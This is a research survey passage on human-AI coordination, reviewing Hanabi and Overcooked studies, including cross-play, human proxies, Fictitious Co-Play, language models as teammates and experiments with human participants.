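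When the population has both, the agent can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit. It copies a member of the population for the first m rounds, long enough to establish how the two can work together. It then commits to a fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, chosen so that the partner's best reply gives the partner about as much as the opening rounds did. A consistent partner will find a reply nearly that good. Çelikok and colleagues measure success by the partner's payoff, compared with the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In their bound on the shortfall, the part due to imperfect imitation is at most

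A^(2(m+1)) · |Θ| · m² · log K / K

where A is the number of actions, |Θ| the number of types and K the number of recorded relationships. With two actions, the first factor is 256 for three rounds of imitation and about 4.2 million for ten. The saving comes from having to imitate only the opening and not the whole relationship.

This result is more hopeful than the lever game suggests, since the agent does not need to predict everything a person will do. But it depends heavily on the person, who has to adapt once the agent has stopped adapting. The colleagues in the example adapted too, by telling the assistant less. The proof also assumes that the records include each player's private type, which logs of real work seldom do, and that people are consistent with any partner, including a machine. Çelikok and colleagues give no experiment that tests this.

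## Tests with simulated partners

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test coordination on software first. The two main designs are cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, and games with a human proxy, which is a model trained on records of human play.

Cross-play needs no human data and quickly exposes a training method that settles on arbitrary conventions, but it includes no human behaviour. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes good cross-play between runs of one algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. Agents from separate runs that can't work together are unlikely to work well with strangers, but agents that can may just share the same odd habits. A human proxy adds human habits, but only those of the people in the records, and only as accurately as the model has copied them.

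### Cross-play in Hanabi and Overcooked

"The Hanabi Challenge", the 2019 paper that proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, reported an early test of how learned agents play with unfamiliar partners. It used the ten best agents from one learning algorithm and the best agent from another. In two-player games, each averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself. They scored far less with each other, and some averaged almost nothing with any partner but themselves. A team that lost all three lives scored zero, so a few misread hints could cost it every point. An attempt to pair learned agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, failed because SmartBot crashed when its partners made moves that its rules assumed nobody would make.

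The second algorithm in that study shows how cross-play can make a method look better than it is. Its separate runs all learned nearly the same strategy, in which a hint about rank usually meant that the newest card was playable. These agents would probably have done well in cross-play with one another, but the one that the researchers paired with outsiders did badly.

Agents can also score poorly in cross-play for a reason that has little to do with conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in the original Overcooked often fail because a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb, and Bob guesses the animal from the number. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even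 for the other, so the two have nothing to agree on. Agents from different self-play runs still failed together because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play and ten more with one change. At intervals they let the second group play each other, saved every tenth moment of those games, and started later training games from the saved moments. The agents still learned only with copies of themselves. The average scores were:

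| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, other agents | With saved moments, own copy | With saved moments, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had no real gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and in Forced Coordination the saved moments removed almost all of the gap. The argument is somewhat weaker for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but self-play scores also rose, so the gap narrowed only from 118 points to 71.

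Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. A high score is evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar situations, but only weak evidence that it can settle on a convention with a stranger. Handling unfamiliar situations still matters when the partner is a person. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration, they could make an agent stand in a corner, or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, just by leaving plates on several counters. Trials with people in Overcooked can therefore still show whether an agent is a usable partner, but an agent may fail them for reasons unrelated to conventions.

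The replacement, OvercookedV2, gives the two players different information. Each sees only the nearby squares, and the current recipe appears on a display that may be out of one player's sight. The new kitchens come in three kinds:

- In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the player who can see the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, at a cost in points.
- In the Test-Time kitchens there is no such button. The players learn only whether a delivery was correct, and they have to work out signals as they go.
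- In the Demo Cook kitchens, one player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

In the simpler kitchen with a button, self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with each other (wrong deliveries lose points). Training from saved moments raised the average with each other only to −17, so unfamiliar situations can't explain most of the failure. Other-Play raised it to 4.

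### A proxy built from 147,621 human games

None of these tests can show whether an agent fits human conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four human proxies for Hanabi to measure this without recruiting players. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Players there follow the H-Group conventions, a written set of techniques that people learn and combine according to their skill.

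The first step was behaviour cloning, in which a neural network with a memory of the game so far learned to predict each player's next action. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points when playing with their own copies, compared with about 23 for the people. The three-player clones averaged only 5 to 7 and scored zero in at least 66% of their games. A clone learns only from positions that people reached, so one mistake can take it into a position unlike any of them, where it is likely to make another.

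The second step was reinforcement learning through self-play, which favours actions that lead to higher scores. Left alone, this would pull the clone towards arbitrary conventions, so Dizdarević and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. Training minimizes

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_RL(θ) + λ · D_KL( π_clone(· | τ) ‖ π_proxy(· | τ) )

Here θ stands for the proxy's adjustable parameters and τ for everything the player has seen and done so far. L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the penalty. The penalty itself is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

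D_KL = Σ over actions a of π_clone(a | τ) · log [ π_clone(a | τ) / π_proxy(a | τ) ]

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose that in one position the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and discards with probability 0.2. A proxy that does each half the time incurs a penalty of about 0.19, and one that gives the hint only 1% of the time incurs about 3.2. The penalty therefore leaves room for small improvements on human play but strongly discourages the proxy from abandoning something that people usually do. Dizdarević and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

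The finished proxies, playing with copies of themselves, averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points in two-player games and 20.9 and 21.2 in three-player games. They scored zero in at most 0.34% of games.

A proxy can score well without playing like a person, so the researchers made further checks. In two-player games held out of training, the proxy's most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones' did. The person's action was among the proxy's four most likely 95% of the time. In three-player games, the proxies' most likely action matched only 43% or 44% of the time. The proxies also played well with the clones, gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. Dizdarević and colleagues reviewed one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group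 conventions.

A separate two-player experiment tested the effect of the penalty. Without it, reinforcement learning produced an agent that played well with its own copy but badly with the clone, and that chose the person's action only 33% of the time. With λ at 0.08, the match rose to 57%. With a very large λ of 0.7, the agent predicted people almost as well as the clone did, but it also had some of the clone's fragility and scored zero in 113 of 5,000 games.

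These checks make it likely that the proxies use many of the conventions in the records. Hint frequency adds little evidence, since two players could give hints equally often and mean different things by them. A larger problem is that nobody had tested the proxies in live play with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge is the validation that matters most. The proxies respond to a partner's moves within a game but carry nothing over to the next, whereas a person who had lost two games because of the same misunderstanding would probably try something else.

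### Results with the Hanabi proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the human games private so that nobody can train an agent on the partners it will be tested with. They released 3,079 games for training and validation. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games per team size, through an online interface that shows the agent only what a player at the table could see. In three-player games, the entrant's agent may fill one or two seats. Entrants can also have their agents predict human moves in unseen games.

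The table below shows the first results. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents. "Cloning plus penalty" uses the same recipe as the proxies but only the released games. The last two rows, which are for reference, use the full set of human games.

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
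|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a cloned human | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Cloning plus penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, conventions described | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no conventions | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
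| Behaviour cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone, all human games | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
| The proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning, which builds up conventions from the literal content of hints, came first in the two-player game without using any human data. The best response to a cloned human came close, even though the clone, trained on the released games, scored only 2.12 with the proxies. A poor player can apparently still be a useful training partner. When the clone was trained on all the human games, the best response to it scored 22.59, about as much as the proxies scored with each other. That score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the clone and the proxies learned from the same games.

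The gaps between means and medians come mostly from the rule that a team scores zero if it loses all three lives. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of 13.91, so its typical game went well but many others went badly. The gap was more extreme for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025. Its median with conventions described was 0, so it lost all three lives in at least half of its games. For the mean to be 9.91, the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points.

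The three-player ranking is quite different from the two-player one. DeepSeek-R1 came first, followed by the recipe with the penalty, and the best response to a clone fell behind Other-Play. Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained off-belief agent for three players, so this ranking leaves out the strongest two-player method. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 for only 100 games because of the expense, and its lead of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The results for self-play and Fictitious Co-Play each come from a single trained agent. The two-player ranking is therefore more informative, though it too is based on only two proxies and one community of players.

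### Seventeen language models at the table

Language models can play Hanabi without first training on it, and their training data includes a lot of what people write about games, so they might fit in with people more readily than self-play agents do. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The players on each team were separate instances of the same model, and each model played ten deals per team size.

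The researchers used three set-ups:

- The first, called Watson, gave a model the state of the game, the visible cards and what earlier hints had directly revealed.
- Sherlock added a list of what each hidden card could still be, some general strategy, and an instruction to work out probabilities step by step.
- Mycroft took away the ready-made deductions. The model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn, as a person does.

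Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with the minimal prompt. The other models stayed below 10, and nearly all of them scored lower with the fuller instructions. The best reasoning models averaged around 15 to 18 with Sherlock. In Mycroft, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7 points and o3 lost about 1.2. Keeping track of who knows what was evidently a large part of the difficulty, apart from any need for shared conventions.

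Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3-mini into teams of o4-mini. In Mycroft, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 with its own copies, while o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, and in the five-player game the single stronger player added about 1.7 points. By contrast, two strong self-play agents can score almost nothing together.

This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and has a less favorable possible explanation. Level-1 off-belief agents, which use no conventions, scored higher than these teams in two-player games. Teams that score 11 to 15 may have so few conventions that changing partners disrupts little. Separating the two explanations would require cross-play between models that play well enough to depend on conventions.

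Ramesh and colleagues took their human baseline from 80,699 games that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, a board-game website. The best models reached roughly the lower quartile of those scores. Experienced players score about 18 to 23. The study compared teams of people with teams of models, and the two never played together.

These scores can't be compared directly with those from Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that loses its last life keep its points, while the challenge gives it zero. They also paired models with copies of themselves, whereas the challenge used human proxies. Their Sherlock prompt supplied deductions and strategy, while the challenge's prompts described the state of the game and, in one version, the H-Group conventions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues' two-player games with a simple prompt and 5.43 in the challenge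 without conventions. Because the studies differed in more than the partners, those two numbers don't show how much playing with a human-like partner lowered its score.

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports five-player scores out of 100 rather than the usual 25. The best model, again DeepSeek-R1, averaged 30, or 7.5 points if the usual score was multiplied by four. More usefully, the paper also measured how well models interpret each other. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the partner to read the hint, and the partner wrote down its own reading. Another language model then scored how well these statements matched. Across 14 models, those that read their partners' reasons more accurately tended to score higher in the game (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation was weaker (0.58) for predicting how a partner would read one's own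 hint. More capable models may do better at everything, so the correlations do not prove that understanding a partner raises the score.

Training seems to help models coordinate. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Hanabi positions in which a language model had rated the possible moves. Its score in Sherlock games rose by 7.5 points. In a separate game, where a group has to hit a target number without conferring, the share of rounds it won rose from 61% to 73%.

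### Newer models and written programs

Two studies from November 2026, by overlapping teams at Oxford, reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether language models can coordinate with strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. In one, the cat-and-dog game from the work on off-belief learning, Alice can signal with a light or remove the barrier to secure 5 points. The researchers told the models they would play with independent partners.

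In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its written reasoning that either meaning of the light was arbitrary, but still chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that "on" naturally meant dog. Some models turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe option of paying to remove the barrier.

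GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It evidently relied on a shared idea of what was natural, which its copies did not have. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

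Hayler and colleagues fixed the problem in this game by giving every model the same short statement of general principles for coordination. The models then reliably took the safe 5 points. With a human partner, such a statement would help only if its principles happened to match how the person thinks.

Chirra and colleagues asked newer models for something else. The model wrote a program to play the game, ran it with a copy of itself, looked at the results and revised it. It had the rules, but neither the game's source code nor access to the internet. Six independent runs per model then met in cross-play on the OvercookedV2 kitchens that had defeated earlier methods. The table gives average cross-play scores, with the earlier ones taken from Gessler and colleagues:

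| Kitchen | Self-play agents | Best earlier method | Best written programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 (saved moments) | 197 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 (Other-Play) | 211 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 46 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 137 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 6 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 150 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | 6 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 172 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
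| Test-Time Wide | −30 | 23 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 218 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

These are very large improvements. The Test-Time results are especially striking because Gessler and colleagues designed those kitchens so that no fixed signal would work with a stranger. The programs apparently worked out signals with their partners during the game. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together in new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed. GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six published kitchens, so it is less likely to have memorised solutions.

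Results in the cooperative game Yokai support the same conclusion. In a nine-card version where players need not remember the cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 with each other, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play agents. When players did have to remember the cards, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9, while pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

Chirra and colleagues credit the change to more capable models. But their models could also test and revise their programs, while the code-writing models in the other study wrote a program in one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's results hint that testing and revision matter. It did worse than its predecessor at the cat-and-dog game when it chose moves directly, yet the programs it wrote beat every earlier method in all six kitchens, though the games are too different for a firm conclusion.

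The written programs did less well in Hanabi, where they fell short of the strongest trained agents, both with their own copies and in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues then gave the models a description of the H-Group's first-level conventions. The resulting programs outscored the earlier zero-shot methods when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-made program that plays by those conventions. A hybrid agent scored highest, both with that bot and with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies. It trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the written program's moves. The proxies were trained in much the same way, but with a clone of human players in place of the program based on a rulebook.

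This could be a practical route to human partners where people have written their conventions down, but most conventions are unwritten. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people in games that depend on focal points, such as a famous meeting place. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on cultural nuance. An agent could therefore do very well in cross-play with other language models and still miss what is obvious to a human partner.

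### Partners with simulated personalities

Human proxies for Hanabi copy one community's style of play. *CollabBench* (2026) instead tries to cover a range of temperaments. Its simulated players are language models with written profiles based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. To build the profiles, the researchers had several models act out different levels of these traits in a game, grouped similar stretches of behaviour and had a model summarize each group. They kept the profiles that a simulated player followed most consistently. One profile describes an anxious player who hesitates and sends many messages.

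The agent under test then plays two games with these partners. In one, the players search a house for items such as juice and pudding and carry them to a table. The other is Overcooked with the option to send messages. Teams took 9.3% more steps in the house and scored 23.1% lower in Overcooked when the partners had profiles than when they were ordinary partners.

GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B scored nearly the same as first player in Overcooked, all between 135 and 137. *CollabBench* also uses a language model to rate each agent's helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. GPT-5.2 did best on most of these ratings in the house-search game. Ratings were generally lower in Overcooked, where timing is tighter. The ratings should be treated with some caution because DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge, the simulated partner and one of the models tested.

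The training experiments show that an agent can earn a good task score without cooperating with its partner. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the simulated players and rewarded it for both efficiency and considerate behaviour. In the house-search game, its average number of steps fell from 84.5 to 71.6 in one role and from 90.0 to 63.7 in the other. When they rewarded only efficiency, or trained the model with partners that had no profiles, it also became much faster, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

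*CollabBench* includes a small test with 15 people, who each played one house-search task with three versions of the model. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. People rated the fully trained version higher on helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the version trained only for efficiency as capable but cold. So some of the improvement carried over from simulated partners to real ones. But the study didn't train a version with partners that lacked profiles, so it can't establish whether the simulated personalities helped beyond giving the model practice at the task.

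## Experiments pairing people with self-play agents in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues (2019) built their simplified Overcooked to test their prediction that self-play would produce poor teammates for people. In 2021, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same game to test whether an agent could become a good teammate without human data. Overcooked has since become a standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

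### Training an agent with a cloned player

Carroll and colleagues first recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps in each of the five kitchens. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone (220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room). This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, all from reasonably competent pairs.

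They split these games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to make a model of a player from each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other was the human proxy for testing the finished agents. Each clone was a small neural network that received 64 facts about the game, such as where the nearest onion was and how full each pot was. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had them take a random action after three timesteps in the same place. In three kitchens, most clones scored about as well with their own copies as an average person did with another person, but they did considerably worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

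The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a best response to the first clone, which they treated as part of the environment. An agent that started out with a competent clone often never learned to cook well, because the clone earned points without the agent's help. In four of the kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the copy of the agent with the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

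They compared this clone-trained agent with two agents trained without human data. One used ordinary self-play, and the other used population-based training, in which three agents practised in every pairing and the procedure regularly replaced the weakest with a copy of the strongest that had slightly altered training settings.

Both of these agents scored very well with their usual partners but far lower with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even a plain clone, which was trained only to imitate people and not to score points. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the proxy, but still scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself. The gap between those two roughly indicates how much a more accurate model of the partner would have helped.

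Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison in two kitchens with a planning program instead of a learned policy. The planner computed the best joint plan, took its own first step, then planned again based on what the partner did. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score dropped drastically with the proxy. Much of the drop seems to have come from speed, because its plans relied on a partner who never wasted a step, and people play much more slowly than that.

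### Sixty people and three types of agent

For the test with people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 players aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent (self-play, population-based or clone-trained) and played one game of 400 timesteps, about a minute, in each of the five kitchens. Everyone went through the kitchens in the same order.

The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). People scored higher with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-based one (p < .01). In some kitchens, they also scored higher with it than pairs of people had together.

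The advantage appeared in three kitchens. In the other two, the clone-trained agent did only about as well as the better of its two rivals. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this was due to the quality of the clones, since training with a poor imitation of a person still prepares an agent for the wrong behavior. The clones were poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. But everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so differences between kitchens may also reflect how much practice people had had.

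The effect was also weaker overall with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues explain this mainly by people's ability to adapt. A person can learn an agent's odd routine during a game and work around it, while the proxy never learns. That helps the self-play agents most, since they have the oddest routines. The clones also predicted real people less well than they predicted the proxy, which was built from the same set of recorded games. The difference may also arise because the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and reran the simulations but not the games with people, so the two sets of results come from slightly different agents.

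The strength of the human result depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of about 300 games after inspecting the recordings. Some were broken or too short. In many others the person made little attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. The removals were spread fairly evenly, with 11 games from the self-play agent and 15 from each of the others. With every game included, the effect of agent type was weaker (F(2, 250) = 4.10; the paper reports p < .01, but this statistic corresponds to about .02). The clone-trained agent still beat the population-based agent, but its lead over self-play, the study's central comparison, was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = .06). It is reasonable to exclude games in which the person didn't seem to be trying, but people who test an agent's limits are also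 real users.

### One-pot habits and collisions

The recordings suggest why self-play agents were awkward partners. The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to collect a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

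In Coordination Ring, two players can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise, and either works if both do it. For any part of the job, the self-play agents usually allowed for only one direction. People had no fixed preference, so they often collided with the agents and kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It tended to carry onions by whichever route the person had left free, but when it carried a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was standing there.

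The self-play agents had a third habit in Cramped Room. After picking up a soup, they always stepped right and then down to deliver it, even when a person in the top right corner blocked the way and another route was open. The team's score recovered only because players worked this out and kept clear of the corner.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Cloning requires human games for every task, and collecting them is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same benefit using only artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages.

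In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differed only in their random starting weights, but that is enough for separate runs to settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on. The researchers regularly saved copies of each agent during training and afterwards kept three of them. The first was from the start, when the agent still acted at random, the second was from the point where it earned about half its final score, and the third was the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners with many conventions and three levels of skill. The weaker partners needed no extra training because they were saved during the same runs that produced the finished agents.

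In the second stage, they froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent with them, drawing one partner at random for each game. If P is the partner population and J(π, πᵢ) is the average score of policy π with partner πᵢ, the objective is to

maximize over π the average of J(π, πᵢ) over all partners πᵢ in P

Because the frozen partners never adjust to the new agent, it has to adjust to them. Its network has a memory of the game so far, which lets it respond to how a particular partner has behaved.

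Strouse and colleagues then tried three variations of the training method: removing the two earlier copies of each partner, varying the partners' network designs, and doing both. They tested each version with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a human proxy cloned from recorded games, a mixed group of self-play agents, and agents that acted at random. The table shows average deliveries in games of 540 timesteps.

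| Version of the method | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| No earlier copies | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Varied network designs added | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Varied designs, no earlier copies | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier copies, deliveries with the proxy fell by more than half, even though the agent still trained with 32 partners from separate runs. Training with skilled partners who had different conventions was evidently not enough. The number of partners mattered less. The full method made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy when it used four self-play runs instead of 32, and 10.8 when it used 128.

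*On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (2024) reports that earlier copies of an agent do not represent human skill levels. A half-trained network does not necessarily make the same mistakes as a beginner, so training with these copies may not have taught the agent to work with beginners.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After instructions and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and had a different type of agent as a partner in each of those four. This within-participant design compares agents using the same people, so a few unusually good players cannot favour one agent by chance. Participants earned 10 cents for every dish served. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners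 they preferred.

The agents came from four training methods, plus the version of Fictitious Co-Play without earlier copies:

- Self-play.
- Population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairs.
- The cloned-human method of Carroll and colleagues.
- Fictitious Co-Play.

People delivered the most soups with Fictitious Co-Play. Its lead was significant over the cloned-human method (t(1707) = 7.8), population play (t(1707) = 8.2) and self-play (t(1707) = 12.3), all p < .001. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so these values indicate how reliable each lead is, not how many soups it was worth. Fictitious Co-Play did at least as well as the other three methods in every kitchen. The cloned-human method also beat self-play (t(1707) = 4.5, p < .001), which repeats the central finding of 2019 with different software and more people.

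Leaving out the earlier copies hurt performance as much with people as with the proxy (t(797) = 14.4, p < .001). The t statistic is larger than the one for self-play and comes from a similar number of games per agent, so people probably did about as badly with this version as with ordinary self-play.

Participants also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to each of the other agents, though only narrowly to the cloned-human agent (p = .047). They delivered about as many soups with the population-play agent as with the cloned-human agent, but clearly preferred the cloned-human agent (p = .003).

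The recordings fit what Carroll and colleagues had seen. The other agents used one of the two pots much more than the other. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used its more frequent pot only 55.5% of the time, which is close to how people split their use. It also spent the most time moving, 35% of timesteps, and moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it was blocked less often. One participant noticed that some partners walked around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

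People moved surprisingly little. In training, a self-play agent hardly ever has a partner who mostly stands still, because its copies have all learned to keep busy. Clones of human players and some half-trained agents do stand still.

Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent that had trained with a rough model of human play, and a better model might have narrowed the gap. Strouse and colleagues built the model by cloning human play from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had. They report that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones, but the earlier clones were poor in two kitchens.

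### How bad self-play was, and for whom

Self-play did worse than the best alternative in both studies, and a later experiment had a similar result. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 59 people play 45-second rounds in the five original kitchens with two agents. One was trained with standard self-play. The other also trained with copies of itself, but randomly varying extra rewards for delivering soups, filling dishes and adding onions made the copies behave differently from game to game. People served significantly fewer dishes with the standard agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where one player does all three of those jobs and the extra rewards could vary only that player's behaviour.

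People paired with self-play agents did worse, but the agents were still of some use to them in this game. People learned the agents' routines and kept cooking. Bonuses in Strouse and colleagues' study averaged $6.74, which corresponds to about 67 dishes over 20 one-minute games, though that figure pools all types of agent.

However, a completed soup is weak evidence of teamwork. In most of the kitchens one person can make the soup alone, so a pair can score points while the agent contributes little. Neither study compared its teams with people cooking alone. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much each player's actions in Overcooked relied on the other's. Even leading agents seldom got people to rely on them, and teams with higher scores did not necessarily cooperate more. The collisions and idle waiting are in some ways more informative than the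 scores, because they are visible failures of coordination.

The short games also limit the conclusions. Each lasted about a minute, and people played only a handful with each agent type, so they had little time to learn a partner's habits. With an hour of practice, they might have worked around a self-play agent's habits almost completely, or they might have grown tired of always giving way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that many earlier studies in Overcooked had games of 400 or 600 timesteps. It used four-minute games instead, partly to see whether agents adapt during a game.

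The researchers recruited players online and did not select them for skill at the game. Experts might expose other weaknesses in the agents. They might plan further ahead, so that an agent that ignores the plan hinders them more, or they might adapt faster and lose less as a result.

It was also a single game with one recipe and a known scoring rule, and both players could see the whole kitchen. The partners had to agree on little besides who goes where and who does which job. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) made the choices harder by adding tomatoes. In its new kitchens, a soup that mixes ingredients may earn nothing, so the players have to agree during the game on what to make.

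Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so each agent could learn a fixed route instead of a general way of cooking. The stubbornness they saw may come partly from this narrow training and partly from self-play. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent on all five kitchens, and self-play still came last of the four methods, so narrow training can't be the whole explanation. But five is still a small number, and the agents had practised in every kitchen where they played with people.

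### Human habits, or a wider range of situations

Carroll and colleagues raised a rival explanation for their result. A clone acts more randomly than a finished self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone meets many more situations, such as plates in odd places, half-filled pots and a partner blocking the corridor. Perhaps that variety helped, and the clone's resemblance to a person made no difference.

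They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should expose an agent to more variety than self-play does, yet agents trained that way failed with people much as self-play agents did. The planner could handle any situation because it made a new plan at every step, but it still did badly when it misjudged its partner.

The first reason has not held up well. Carroll and colleagues' population had only three agents, which practised together and could easily have become alike. Strouse and colleagues, whose own population of 32 did better than self-play, suggest that this is why the smaller one did not. The planner is better evidence. No situation was unfamiliar to it, and it did worse because its predictions of how people move were wrong. However, Carroll and colleagues could run it in only two kitchens and never paired it with real people.

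The success of Fictitious Co-Play favours the rival explanation. Its agent was trained without human data and still did better than one trained with a human clone. The most important part of its training was the inclusion of unskilled partners, who create unusual situations. Population play, also without human data, matched the cloned-human method on score. Gessler and colleagues later found that using saved moments from other agents' games closes much of the cross-play gap, which also fits this explanation, though they showed it only in simulation.

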